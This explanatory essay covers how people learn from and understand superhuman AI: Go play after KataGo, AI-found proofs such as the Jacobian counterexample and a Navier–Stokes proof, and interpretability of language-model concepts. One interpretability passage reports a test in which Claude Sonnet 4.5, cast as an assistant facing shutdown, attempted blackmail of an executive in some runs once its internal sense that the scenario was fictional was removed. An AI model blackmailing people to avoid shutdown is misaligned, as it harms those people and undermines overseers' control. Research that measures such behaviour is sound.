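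For each position, researchers used KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human, to choose the best move it could find. They compared the chance of winning after KataGo's move with the chance after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human lost three points and scored 97 out of 100. These scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs.

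Players also became more original. At some point in every game, a move makes the sequence different from all earlier games on record. After 2016, this move came sooner than the previous trend would suggest. Before then, such moves scored about 0.6 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards they scored only about 0.1 points lower, even though the other moves had improved by 0.6 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these small gains can add up.

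A player could score better by memorising the openings KataGo recommends without understanding any of them. Shin and colleagues tested this by leaving out the moves that matched KataGo's, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though almost every game is unlike any earlier one by move 21, which makes memorising the best reply impracticable. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Memory probably accounts for part of the gain, but players also seem to have learned something they can apply to new positions. They may not be able to put it into words, since a good feel for where to play is enough to raise the score.

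In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues that the same data show Go programs having minimal impact on human performance. Some of the measured improvement could also reflect a shared style, because KataGo did the scoring and many players had trained with KataGo or similar programs. Still, KataGo can beat every professional, so playing more like it is mostly an improvement.

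A newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), found a change in professional play that would be hard to get by memorising. It used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how far control of one part of the board depended on what happened in others. Since strong programs arrived, professionals have kept more connections between parts of the board going at once, and superhuman programs now keep only slightly more going, if any. Long practice may let professionals treat a whole group of stones as one item in working memory.

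The effect on variety is less encouraging, since people who all learn from the same programs may end up with the same ideas. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews evidence that the new programs disrupted Go openings only modestly and briefly when compared with four centuries of recorded games. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that openings on an online chess platform became less diverse as players used more AI analysis.

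### Beating KataGo with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He also had five hours a game to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Before the match Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports.

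In the second game, Shin followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without an error. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* explains that players learned such sequences from AI after AlphaGo's debut, and that a single slip in one can badly damage a player's position. Shin had studied the sequence, so he had a good idea of what KataGo would do during those moves. By the end of the sequence, a quarter of the board was settled and KataGo had less room to create complications. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

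The rest of the game was harder to understand. The Guangzhou report notes that when a program starts a fight, or ignores a group of stones that looks vulnerable, a human opponent can be almost certain that the program has an answer prepared. The human infers from the program's strength that the move is sound, without seeing why it works. This is Vingean uncertainty as the losing player experiences it, and it makes people avoid fights they might have won.

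People who assume that a superhuman program always has an answer may never look for its weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs have had blind spots. Researchers have found unusual positions that these programs badly misjudge, and amateurs who learned how to set them up could beat programs that no professional could beat in normal play. The Elo formula can't predict such losses, because it assumes that future games will resemble the ones that produced the ratings. These uneven abilities are one reason to measure AI systems on many scales.

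### What games leave out

As Dean points out, the rules of Go are fixed and AlphaGo gets a single reward at the end of the game, for winning. Go players therefore knew its goal before the first move and could safely assume that every strange move was an attempt to win. Vingean uncertainty depends on knowing the goal, just as Bostrom's reply to Vinge depended on knowing what a superintelligence values. People might have to infer a superintelligence's goal from the same actions they were trying to explain. Even if they knew the goal, they could not foresee the side effects of plans they had not thought of.

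Fixed rules also limit how strange a move can be. AlphaGo could place a stone on any empty point, but it could not invent a new type of stone or enlarge the board. Lee could have considered every move available to it, and he could see where it played even when he didn't understand why. Outside games, a superintelligence might act through technologies people had never heard of.

The whole board is visible in chess and Go, so anyone can replay a game and see every move the program made. Poker is closer to ordinary life because some information is hidden. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) contrasts AlphaGo's open board with professional poker, where players hide their cards, bluff and try to read each other's intentions. Programs have beaten professionals at poker too, so hidden information does not protect people from being outplayed. It also makes the winner's play harder to learn from.

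Game programs are also unusually easy to learn from. A player can give KataGo any position, try as many different moves as they like and see at once how each changes the chance of winning. Much of what Go professionals learned in the past ten years came from practising this way. KataGo does not try to mislead the player, but people could not count on the same help from a superintelligence that had reasons to hide its plans.

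## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

Every move AlphaGo made followed rules that Go players knew. Mathematical proofs also follow fixed rules, but a mathematician can invent new concepts partway through a proof, which can make it stranger than a game of Go. In 2026 AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Fortune (2026) pictured mathematicians watching AI answer them one by one, "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". The proofs are public and experts have begun reading them, so we can check whether humans can follow them.

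People can verify that a result is correct without understanding why it holds. For example, anyone with a calculator can check that 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297, but the multiplication doesn't show how Leonhard Euler found those factors in 1732.

### How Lean checks a proof

Proving that the square root of 2 is not a fraction takes a chain of reasoning, which a calculator can't check. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that mathematicians can write such reasoning as code and check it with a program called an interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant. Many use one called Lean.

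Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. They state in Lean's language that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. They propose *k* = *m* + *n*, and Lean displays the equation still to be proved, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). They cite the distributive law, which is already in Lean's library, and Lean checks that the law fits exactly. If they had proposed *k* = *mn*, the law would not fit and Lean would reject the proof. A research proof can have millions of such steps. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, accepts each one only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

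People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Slides by Macbeth (2025) include a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad that was stated wrongly in a collection of test problems for AI.

They also have to trust the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* But the disproof was wrong because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The release notes from Lean (2026) suggest that Nanoda failed because of a separate bug of its own. In *Postmortem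 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian, the developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report on 28 July. Formal verification is still much more reliable than a tired referee, but it doesn't make a proof completely certain.

### Two older computer proofs

For half a century, mathematicians have had proofs they cannot read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They supposed that some maps needed five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if a slightly smaller map can. Every map smaller than the supposed one can be coloured with four colours,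 so that one could be too, which contradicts the supposition that it needs five.

Anyone can follow that plan, but nobody could check all the computer's cases by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by having Coq, another proof assistant, check the entire argument. The check didn't show mathematicians why four colours are enough, because the reason is spread over all those cases.

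The second proof is far longer, at 200 terabytes. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2<sup>7825</sup> ways to colour that many numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. The researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to cut the search to about a trillion cases, and a supercomputer produced the proof.

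Nothing in those 200 terabytes explains why 7,825 is special. Mathematicians call a proof surveyable if a person can take in all of it, and this one isn't. Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) describes an earlier computer search, completed in 1989, that settled an important question without a surveyable proof. He thinks people are right to be uneasy about depending wholly on software. Prospect's *The future of proof* points out that any competent person could once check any proof, given a few weeks, because its author had already worked through it.

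*Epistemic Value of Proof* questions whether correctness should be the main goal. Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, so a machine that produced only correct proofs would not necessarily be the ideal mathematician. A proof with a trillion cases offers few such ideas. Both older proofs show practical incomprehension, since a patient person could follow any single case.

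### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about which formulas can be undone. The formula 2*x* + 3 turns 5 into 13, and subtracting 3 and then halving turns 13 back into 5. The formula *x*² can't be undone, because it turns both 3 and −3 into 9. A sign of this is that the slope of *x*² is zero at *x* = 0, while the slope of 2*x* + 3 is 2 everywhere.

In three dimensions, three formulas together move each point of space to a new point. The Jacobian determinant corresponds to the slope. It measures how much the formulas stretch or squeeze a tiny region around a point, and wherever it isn't zero, they send neighbouring points to different places. Polynomials are formulas built by adding and multiplying. The conjecture was that if the formulas are polynomials and the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can always undo the move.

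A function can send nearby points to different places and still send two distant points to the same place. On the spiral ramp of a multi-storey car park, for example, two cars close together have different positions on the floor plan, but a car on the second floor can have the same position as one on the fourth. The conjecture was, in effect, that this can't happen when the function is built from polynomials.

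SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* traces the two-dimensional version of the conjecture to 1884 and the general version to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Several mathematicians, two of them famous, announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

On 19 July 2026, just after the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. Alpöge is a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and he credited the company's model Claude Fable 5, which had worked on the problem during the match. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. The counterexample consists of three polynomials:

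(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that these formulas send to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For example, the third formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second point and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 for the third. No formula can send one point back to three places, so the mapping can't be reversed. The determinant takes longer to work out, but the algebra is routine, and everything cancels except −2.

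Checking the counterexample took hours at most. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July. They report that a Lean verification appeared the same day. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* names Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman among the mathematicians who confirmed it.

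### Why the counterexample works

Knowing that everything cancels does not explain why it does. Tao addressed this question on 21 July 2026 in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on his blog What's new. The highest power in the formulas is seven, so the determinant could have contained 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which had to cancel. Three general formulas with the same highest power have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 terms by mistake, and it counts the 120 coefficients of one formula.) He called the result, presented this way, "a massive miracle" and thought brute force was very unlikely to find it.

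Tao's explanation begins with multiplication. Take the cubic polynomial *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6, which is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). There are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one:

- (*x* − 1) times (*x*² − 5*x* + 6)
- (*x* − 2) times (*x*² − 4*x* + 3)
- (*x* − 3) times (*x*² − 3*x* + 2)

So three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic polynomial have the same cubic as their product, and the cubic alone isn't enough to tell which pair was multiplied. The counterexample likewise sends three points to one.

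But suppose we know that the pair was close to the first one, and that the cubic now equals zero at 1.01, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The linear factor must be *x* − 1.01, since 2 and 3 are too far from 1. We can always work out the new pair after a small change like this, as long as the linear factor and the quadratic don't share a root. Multiplication therefore gives different cubics for neighbouring pairs but can give the same cubic for distant ones, like the car park ramp, and the conjecture ruled this out for polynomials.

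The remaining step is to reduce this to three dimensions. A linear polynomial has two coefficients, a quadratic has three and their product has four, so multiplication turns five numbers into four. Tao imposed two conditions. One fixes a number that measures how far the linear factor is from sharing a root with the quadratic, and the other fixes one coefficient of the product. This leaves three dimensions for the pairs of factors and three for their products. The set of pairs that satisfy both conditions must also be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so that polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z* can describe all of them.

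Tao showed that they do with about a page of algebra. But only one of the three types of condition he could have placed on the product works, and he wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". He could follow every line of that step and still felt that something was missing. This resembles what Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure, where people have a correct theory that never feels right. Someone may still find a better explanation, though.

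Others were working on explanations at the same time. Gallagher gave an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and on 23 July Speyer gave a geometric account in which the formulas sweep out the tangent lines of a curve (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). Gao extended Speyer's idea to every dimension above two. In September van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI (van den Essen, 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

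Experts therefore understood most of the result within days. They know less about how Claude Fable 5 found it, which van den Essen said was "not at all clear". The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", except that there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. That is fair to the formula alone, but it is hard to say the same of the explanations by Speyer and Tao, which turned the formula into a method for making more like it.

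### Erdős problem 1196

Problem 1196, one of hundreds that Paul Erdős left open, is about primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve the 60-year-old problem. The AI came up with the main logical step, and leading mathematicians then verified it.

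By June the problem was considered solved. Nautilus mentions neither a Lean proof nor how long the checking took, so this case is weak evidence of how hard the proof was to read. The mathematicians did identify the main step, which is hard to do without following any of the proof. Price's role was also unusual, because an amateur could obtain a proof without being the right person to judge it. Specialists who had not asked for the task then had to understand the proof.

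### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The company published a written proof and a Lean formalisation.

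International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together. They found a flow in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. At that point no outsider had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

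Two weeks later, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

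This is the best evidence so far that AI-made science has become opaque to experts, but two weeks is a short time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Clay problem solved earlier, in 2002 and 2003. Experts took until about 2006 to agree that it was complete, even though they could ask Perelman questions. Gómez-Serrano's complaint was also about the writing, and people can rewrite a paper.

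The proof's ideas may be less foreign to mathematicians than the manuscript is. Several mathematicians told NPR that people had been getting close to a solution. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) names Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa among those who contributed key ideas to the result and got little credit in the press. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem about a simpler set of fluid equations. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that these rivals had published Lean formalisations of their own work. If OpenAI's agents built on such ideas, specialists already have part of what they need to understand the proof.

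As of 22 September, then, experts accepted the proof but could not yet restate its main idea in a way that taught them anything.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a new result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems. According to the article, OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

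A day later, hardly anyone could have judged more than a handful of the 722 manuscripts. If each took a specialist one week, one person would finish in about 14 years, but 722 specialists could finish in a week. In practice, specialists have other work, and someone would first have to match each manuscript with a qualified reader. These staffing problems would arise even if every manuscript were easy to read.

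### Correct results that nobody understands

Jeannot (2026) worries in *The Industrialization of Research* that science could end up with theories that predict experiments accurately but that no human can comprehend. Scientists would then struggle to notice errors in a theory, extend it or know where it stops working, and they might even need AI to explain what AI had discovered. In a slide on the same worry, Macbeth imagines AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in a million incomprehensible lines of code, which mathematicians then spend the rest of their lives trying to interpret.

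Panidapu explains in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that Tao divides work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it. AI has sped up the first two, but Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". Baker also quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians mostly pose problems because trying to solve them develops the field. Tao worries that a solution that arrives early, from a process nobody can inspect, might therefore do mathematics more harm than good.

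The harm may already be showing. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports Tao's observation that the people who prompt an AI for a proof often cannot answer questions about it or give talks. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers join the field. The paper also quotes Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". Nobody seems to have measured the drop in seminars, and the Jacobian counterexample set off a burst of new work within a week. But readers had unusually strong encouragement in that case, because the formula refutes a famous conjecture and fits in a social media post.

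AI can also help people understand mathematical results. According to the blog Noahpinion, Tao turned to AI to help him understand the Jacobian counterexample. Tao himself says only that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations. Gao says that the main idea of his paper was his own and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. Baker says he has used AI to better understand mathematical ideas that interest him, and he regards such understanding as the purpose of research.

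In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes what happened after an AI produced a solution to one of their open problems. The solution gave them the motivation to look for a proof, some confidence about the right answer and a general direction. They weren't sure that reading the AI's proof had improved their intuition, but the AI gave good feedback on their own attempt. The process took so long that they fell behind on other work, and they now expect a flood of such proofs.

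These reports come from experts, who can tell when an explanation is wrong. They are weaker evidence that AI could help non-experts, because an explanation can persuade people without informing them. Digesting a proof can also mean simply editing it. Macbeth took an AI-written solution to a 1987 competition problem and cleaned it up by hand. The result was a short argument that one of the unknowns lies between −22 and 22, followed by an instruction to try every case.

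### Too many to read, or too hard for anyone

Human proofs can also be hard to follow. Shinichi Mochizuki published a very long proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, in a refereed journal, although other experts doubted it. *Various and Sundry* reported in July 2026 that a group called LANA had located a precise gap in the proof, at the step that Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had questioned in 2018. The experts could not follow the proof at that step because an argument was missing. A Lean proof at least rules out a missing argument, provided the kernel is sound and the formal statement is right, so a reader who gets stuck knows that the argument is there.

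A proof can be too long to read even when no step is difficult. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London compares two counterexamples found by machines, one to a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck and one to a conjecture of Erdős. He calls the Grothendieck example far easier, "a thousand lines, not a million", though he found it more interesting.

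The record of an AI's search can be even longer. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text while working on Navier–Stokes. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 600 years to read it all. Nobody has to, because the finished proof is 166 pages, but anyone who wanted to know how the agents found the proof would have to start with that text or have another program summarise it.

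A result that was hard in kind would be short enough to read, and Lean would accept every step, but capable specialists would still be unable to restate its main idea after years of trying, even with help. None of the cases from 2026 fits this description. The Jacobian counterexample came closest for about two days, until Tao and others showed that the idea behind it was multiplication. The Navier–Stokes proof could still fit, but it is too new to judge, and readers have so far complained mainly about its density.

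All these results also answer questions people asked, in terms people defined. A Lean proof must state its theorem in definitions a person can read, even if the middle of the proof contains ideas nobody has named. Jeannot worries about theories built on intermediate ideas that no human chose, and mathematicians have not yet had to read one. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts came closer to that situation, although researchers had already removed every concept that seemed impossible to teach.

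## Concepts inside language models that have no human word

Jeannot's worry about theories built on ideas that no human chose may already apply to the concepts inside language models. During training, a model isn't given a list of concepts but forms whatever internal distinctions help it predict text, and people may not make all of the same ones. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, have found many familiar concepts inside models, but they have mostly looked for familiar ones.

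*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model uses internally but humans have no adequate concept for. Lacking a concept is more serious than lacking a word. In one of the paper's examples, Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers call both "blue". An English speaker can learn the difference from a paint chart in a minute, so the missing word isn't a case of cognitive closure.

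### How researchers find a concept

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers called an activation, and each layer of the network revises the list. A concept is usually a pattern across many of these numbers. Researchers call the simplest kind of pattern a direction, and its strength can vary.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find the direction for a topic by asking a model to "Tell me about" it, recording the activation just before the model answers, and subtracting the average activation for 100 other topics. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only three. If the activation were (5, 2, 7) for volcanoes and the average for other topics were (4, 2, 3), the direction for volcanoes would be (1, 0, 4).

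Some concepts have more complicated shapes. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Engels and others, who found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to do arithmetic with days.

Researchers can also look for patterns without choosing a concept first. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each of the language model's activations from a few patterns in a large collection. They then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and label the pattern with what those texts have in common. But the label can be misleading. In experiments by Menon and others, some patterns matched recognisable features of the text but had little effect on what the model computed.

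Researchers test whether a pattern affects a model's answer by changing the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" wasn't in the sentence or the answer, but the researchers found the pattern for "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much better evidence than a correlation, since the model evidently used the pattern to get its answer.

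### The proposal to look for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues think the usual methods would tend to miss a xeno-representation. To find a model's representation of deception, a researcher needs examples that people have already sorted into deceptive and honest. Sparse autoencoders don't need sorted examples, but researchers still tend to judge the patterns these tools find by whether people can label them. So the representations found in models may seem familiar partly because of how people have searched for them.

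Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Locating it means being able to say where it occurs, measure how active it is and change it with consistent effects. Interpreting it also requires being able to say what it represents. They imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. All of these upset an expectation, but the pattern might represent something more specific that people have never noticed.

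In the proposed experiments, researchers would look for a structure inside the model that recurs across many prompts and datasets, without starting from a human concept. They would then strengthen, remove or replace the structure and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance can garble a model's output. They would run the final test on new data, because searching through enough patterns and outcomes will turn up some coincidences. The effect could be meaningless to people, such as a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter *a*. Researchers would try to interpret the structure only after these tests. It would be a candidate xeno-representation if it stayed stable while every attempt to label it gave a weak or inconsistent result.

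Pierucci and colleagues propose a research programme but haven't carried out these experiments, and they describe their examples as hypothetical. Nobody has yet confirmed a xeno-representation.

The last step of the programme is the least reliable. Attempts to label a structure could fail because no human concept fits it, or because nobody has thought of the right one yet. The definition doesn't clearly distinguish these cases either. Pierucci and colleagues' first example, the "echoid", makes distant words share a letter, and they admit people could describe it completely. They also hope researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations, which would be impossible if human minds were closed to all of them.

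A teaching experiment, like the one in which grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, might help show whether people can learn such a concept. Researchers could show people hundreds of texts that activate the structure and hundreds that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to sort them correctly, they would have acquired something close to the model's concept, even if they couldn't put it into words. If they failed after long practice, the concept might be impossible for them to learn, or just very complicated.

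### A model with twenty yes-or-no features

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that human descriptions can't cover every property of a model. They treat a property as any set of the model's internal states, so the model has the property whenever its state is in the set. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could go in one numbered list. But if a model had infinitely many possible states, then by Cantor's theorem the sets of states could not all fit in a numbered list, so some properties would have no description.

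Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this means every property has a description, though it may be impractically long.

Suppose a model's state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text is in French and whether it mentions money. The model then has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible states. One way to describe a property is to go through the states in order, writing 1 for each state that has the property and 0 for each that doesn't, which takes 1,048,576 bits. There are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> different properties, a number with 315,653 digits.

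Some properties have much shorter descriptions. For example, "at least 11 of the 20 features are present" describes 431,910 states in a few words. But Yampolskiy's counting argument also applies here, and it shows that almost every property needs a description of more than a million bits, whatever language people use. There are fewer than 2<sup>1,000,001</sup> strings of a million bits or less, so fewer than one property in 2<sup>48,575</sup> can have a description that short.

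A million bits would fit on a floppy disk, but reading them aloud at one a second would take 12 days without stopping, and the reader would understand the property no better at the end. They could still look up whether any given state has the property, and they would understand each of the 20 features. This is practical incomprehension rather than cognitive closure, because the list uses no concept that the reader lacks. Closure would require some of the features themselves to be beyond human understanding, and counting properties can't show whether any are.

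A model's storage is also limited. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion states, so a typical property takes about 1.1 trillion bits to describe. A model with 50 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds only 800 billion bits, which isn't enough to store even one such property. Anything the model computes has a description no longer than the model's file plus the program that runs it. So no actual model could use the properties that have no finite description, which exist only in the infinite case. Any xeno-representation that researchers located would also have a finite description, namely their instructions for locating it.

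Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses. Counting the properties therefore gives little reason to expect xeno-representations in particular.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues studied how much of its internal activity a language model can readily put into words. For each token, they calculated how a small change to an activation would affect the chance of the model producing that token, then or later in the text. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts so that it reflected the model's general readiness to produce the token rather than the context of one passage. This gave them a direction for every token. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. The J-space consists of the patterns that combine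 a small number of these directions.

The lens can pick up steps that a model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the lens's list in successively later layers. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it, and after the researchers swapped in the direction for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

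In the layers where the J-space matters, about 25 of its directions are typically active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Even for a single concept, such as a country, only 6–7% of the pattern lies in the J-space. Yet that small part has more influence than the rest on what the model names. When the researchers swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

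The part outside the J-space can include concepts that people have, such as the number of characters in a line. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines in about the right places, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens, and changing the directions for numbers doesn't move the line breaks. If someone asks how long a line is, the numbers do appear, and changing them changes the answer. So before the question, the model was representing the length in a form that the lens couldn't read.

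The same division appears in other tasks. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The patterns that sparse autoencoders find outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, so most of what researchers have identified there seems mundane but understandable.

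The J-space also contains things a model didn't say, and these can also have ordinary names. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. While the model read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with the directions for those words intact, and in 13 after the researchers removed them.

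These experiments can't rule out xeno-representations, because the lens always returns a list of tokens. A pattern that matched no human concept would appear as noise or loosely related words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't be sure whether the lens fails there or the layers contain nothing the model could verbalize. The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token to name. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

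### Translating activations and coining words

An activation may need a sentence to describe it rather than a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One reads an activation and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the copy is to the original, the more of the activation's information the description contains.

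What the second model fails to rebuild might include xeno-representations, but it would also include ordinary detail. A police artist can't reproduce a face exactly from a witness's description, but that doesn't mean the face is beyond human understanding. A good copy can also mislead, because two models that train together might come to use some words as a private code. People reading the description would then miss some of the information that the other model got from it.

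The descriptions seem useful. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reports that AI agents equipped with them did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, though it says the explanations aren't perfect.

If no existing description fits a model's concept, people could make up a new word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes this approach. A good new word could let people refer to the concept directly, as "speed" lets them refer to the distance something covers in a given time.

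Inventing a word is easy, and Pierucci and colleagues have already coined "mycelioid" and "xenofold" for structures that nobody has found. A new word becomes useful when people can tell where it applies, which they often learn from examples. Children learn "red" without a definition, and medical students learn to recognise a rash by seeing many rashes. If a word only means "the pattern at these coordinates in layer 40", researchers can use it to refer to the same thing, but they can't learn from it what that thing is.

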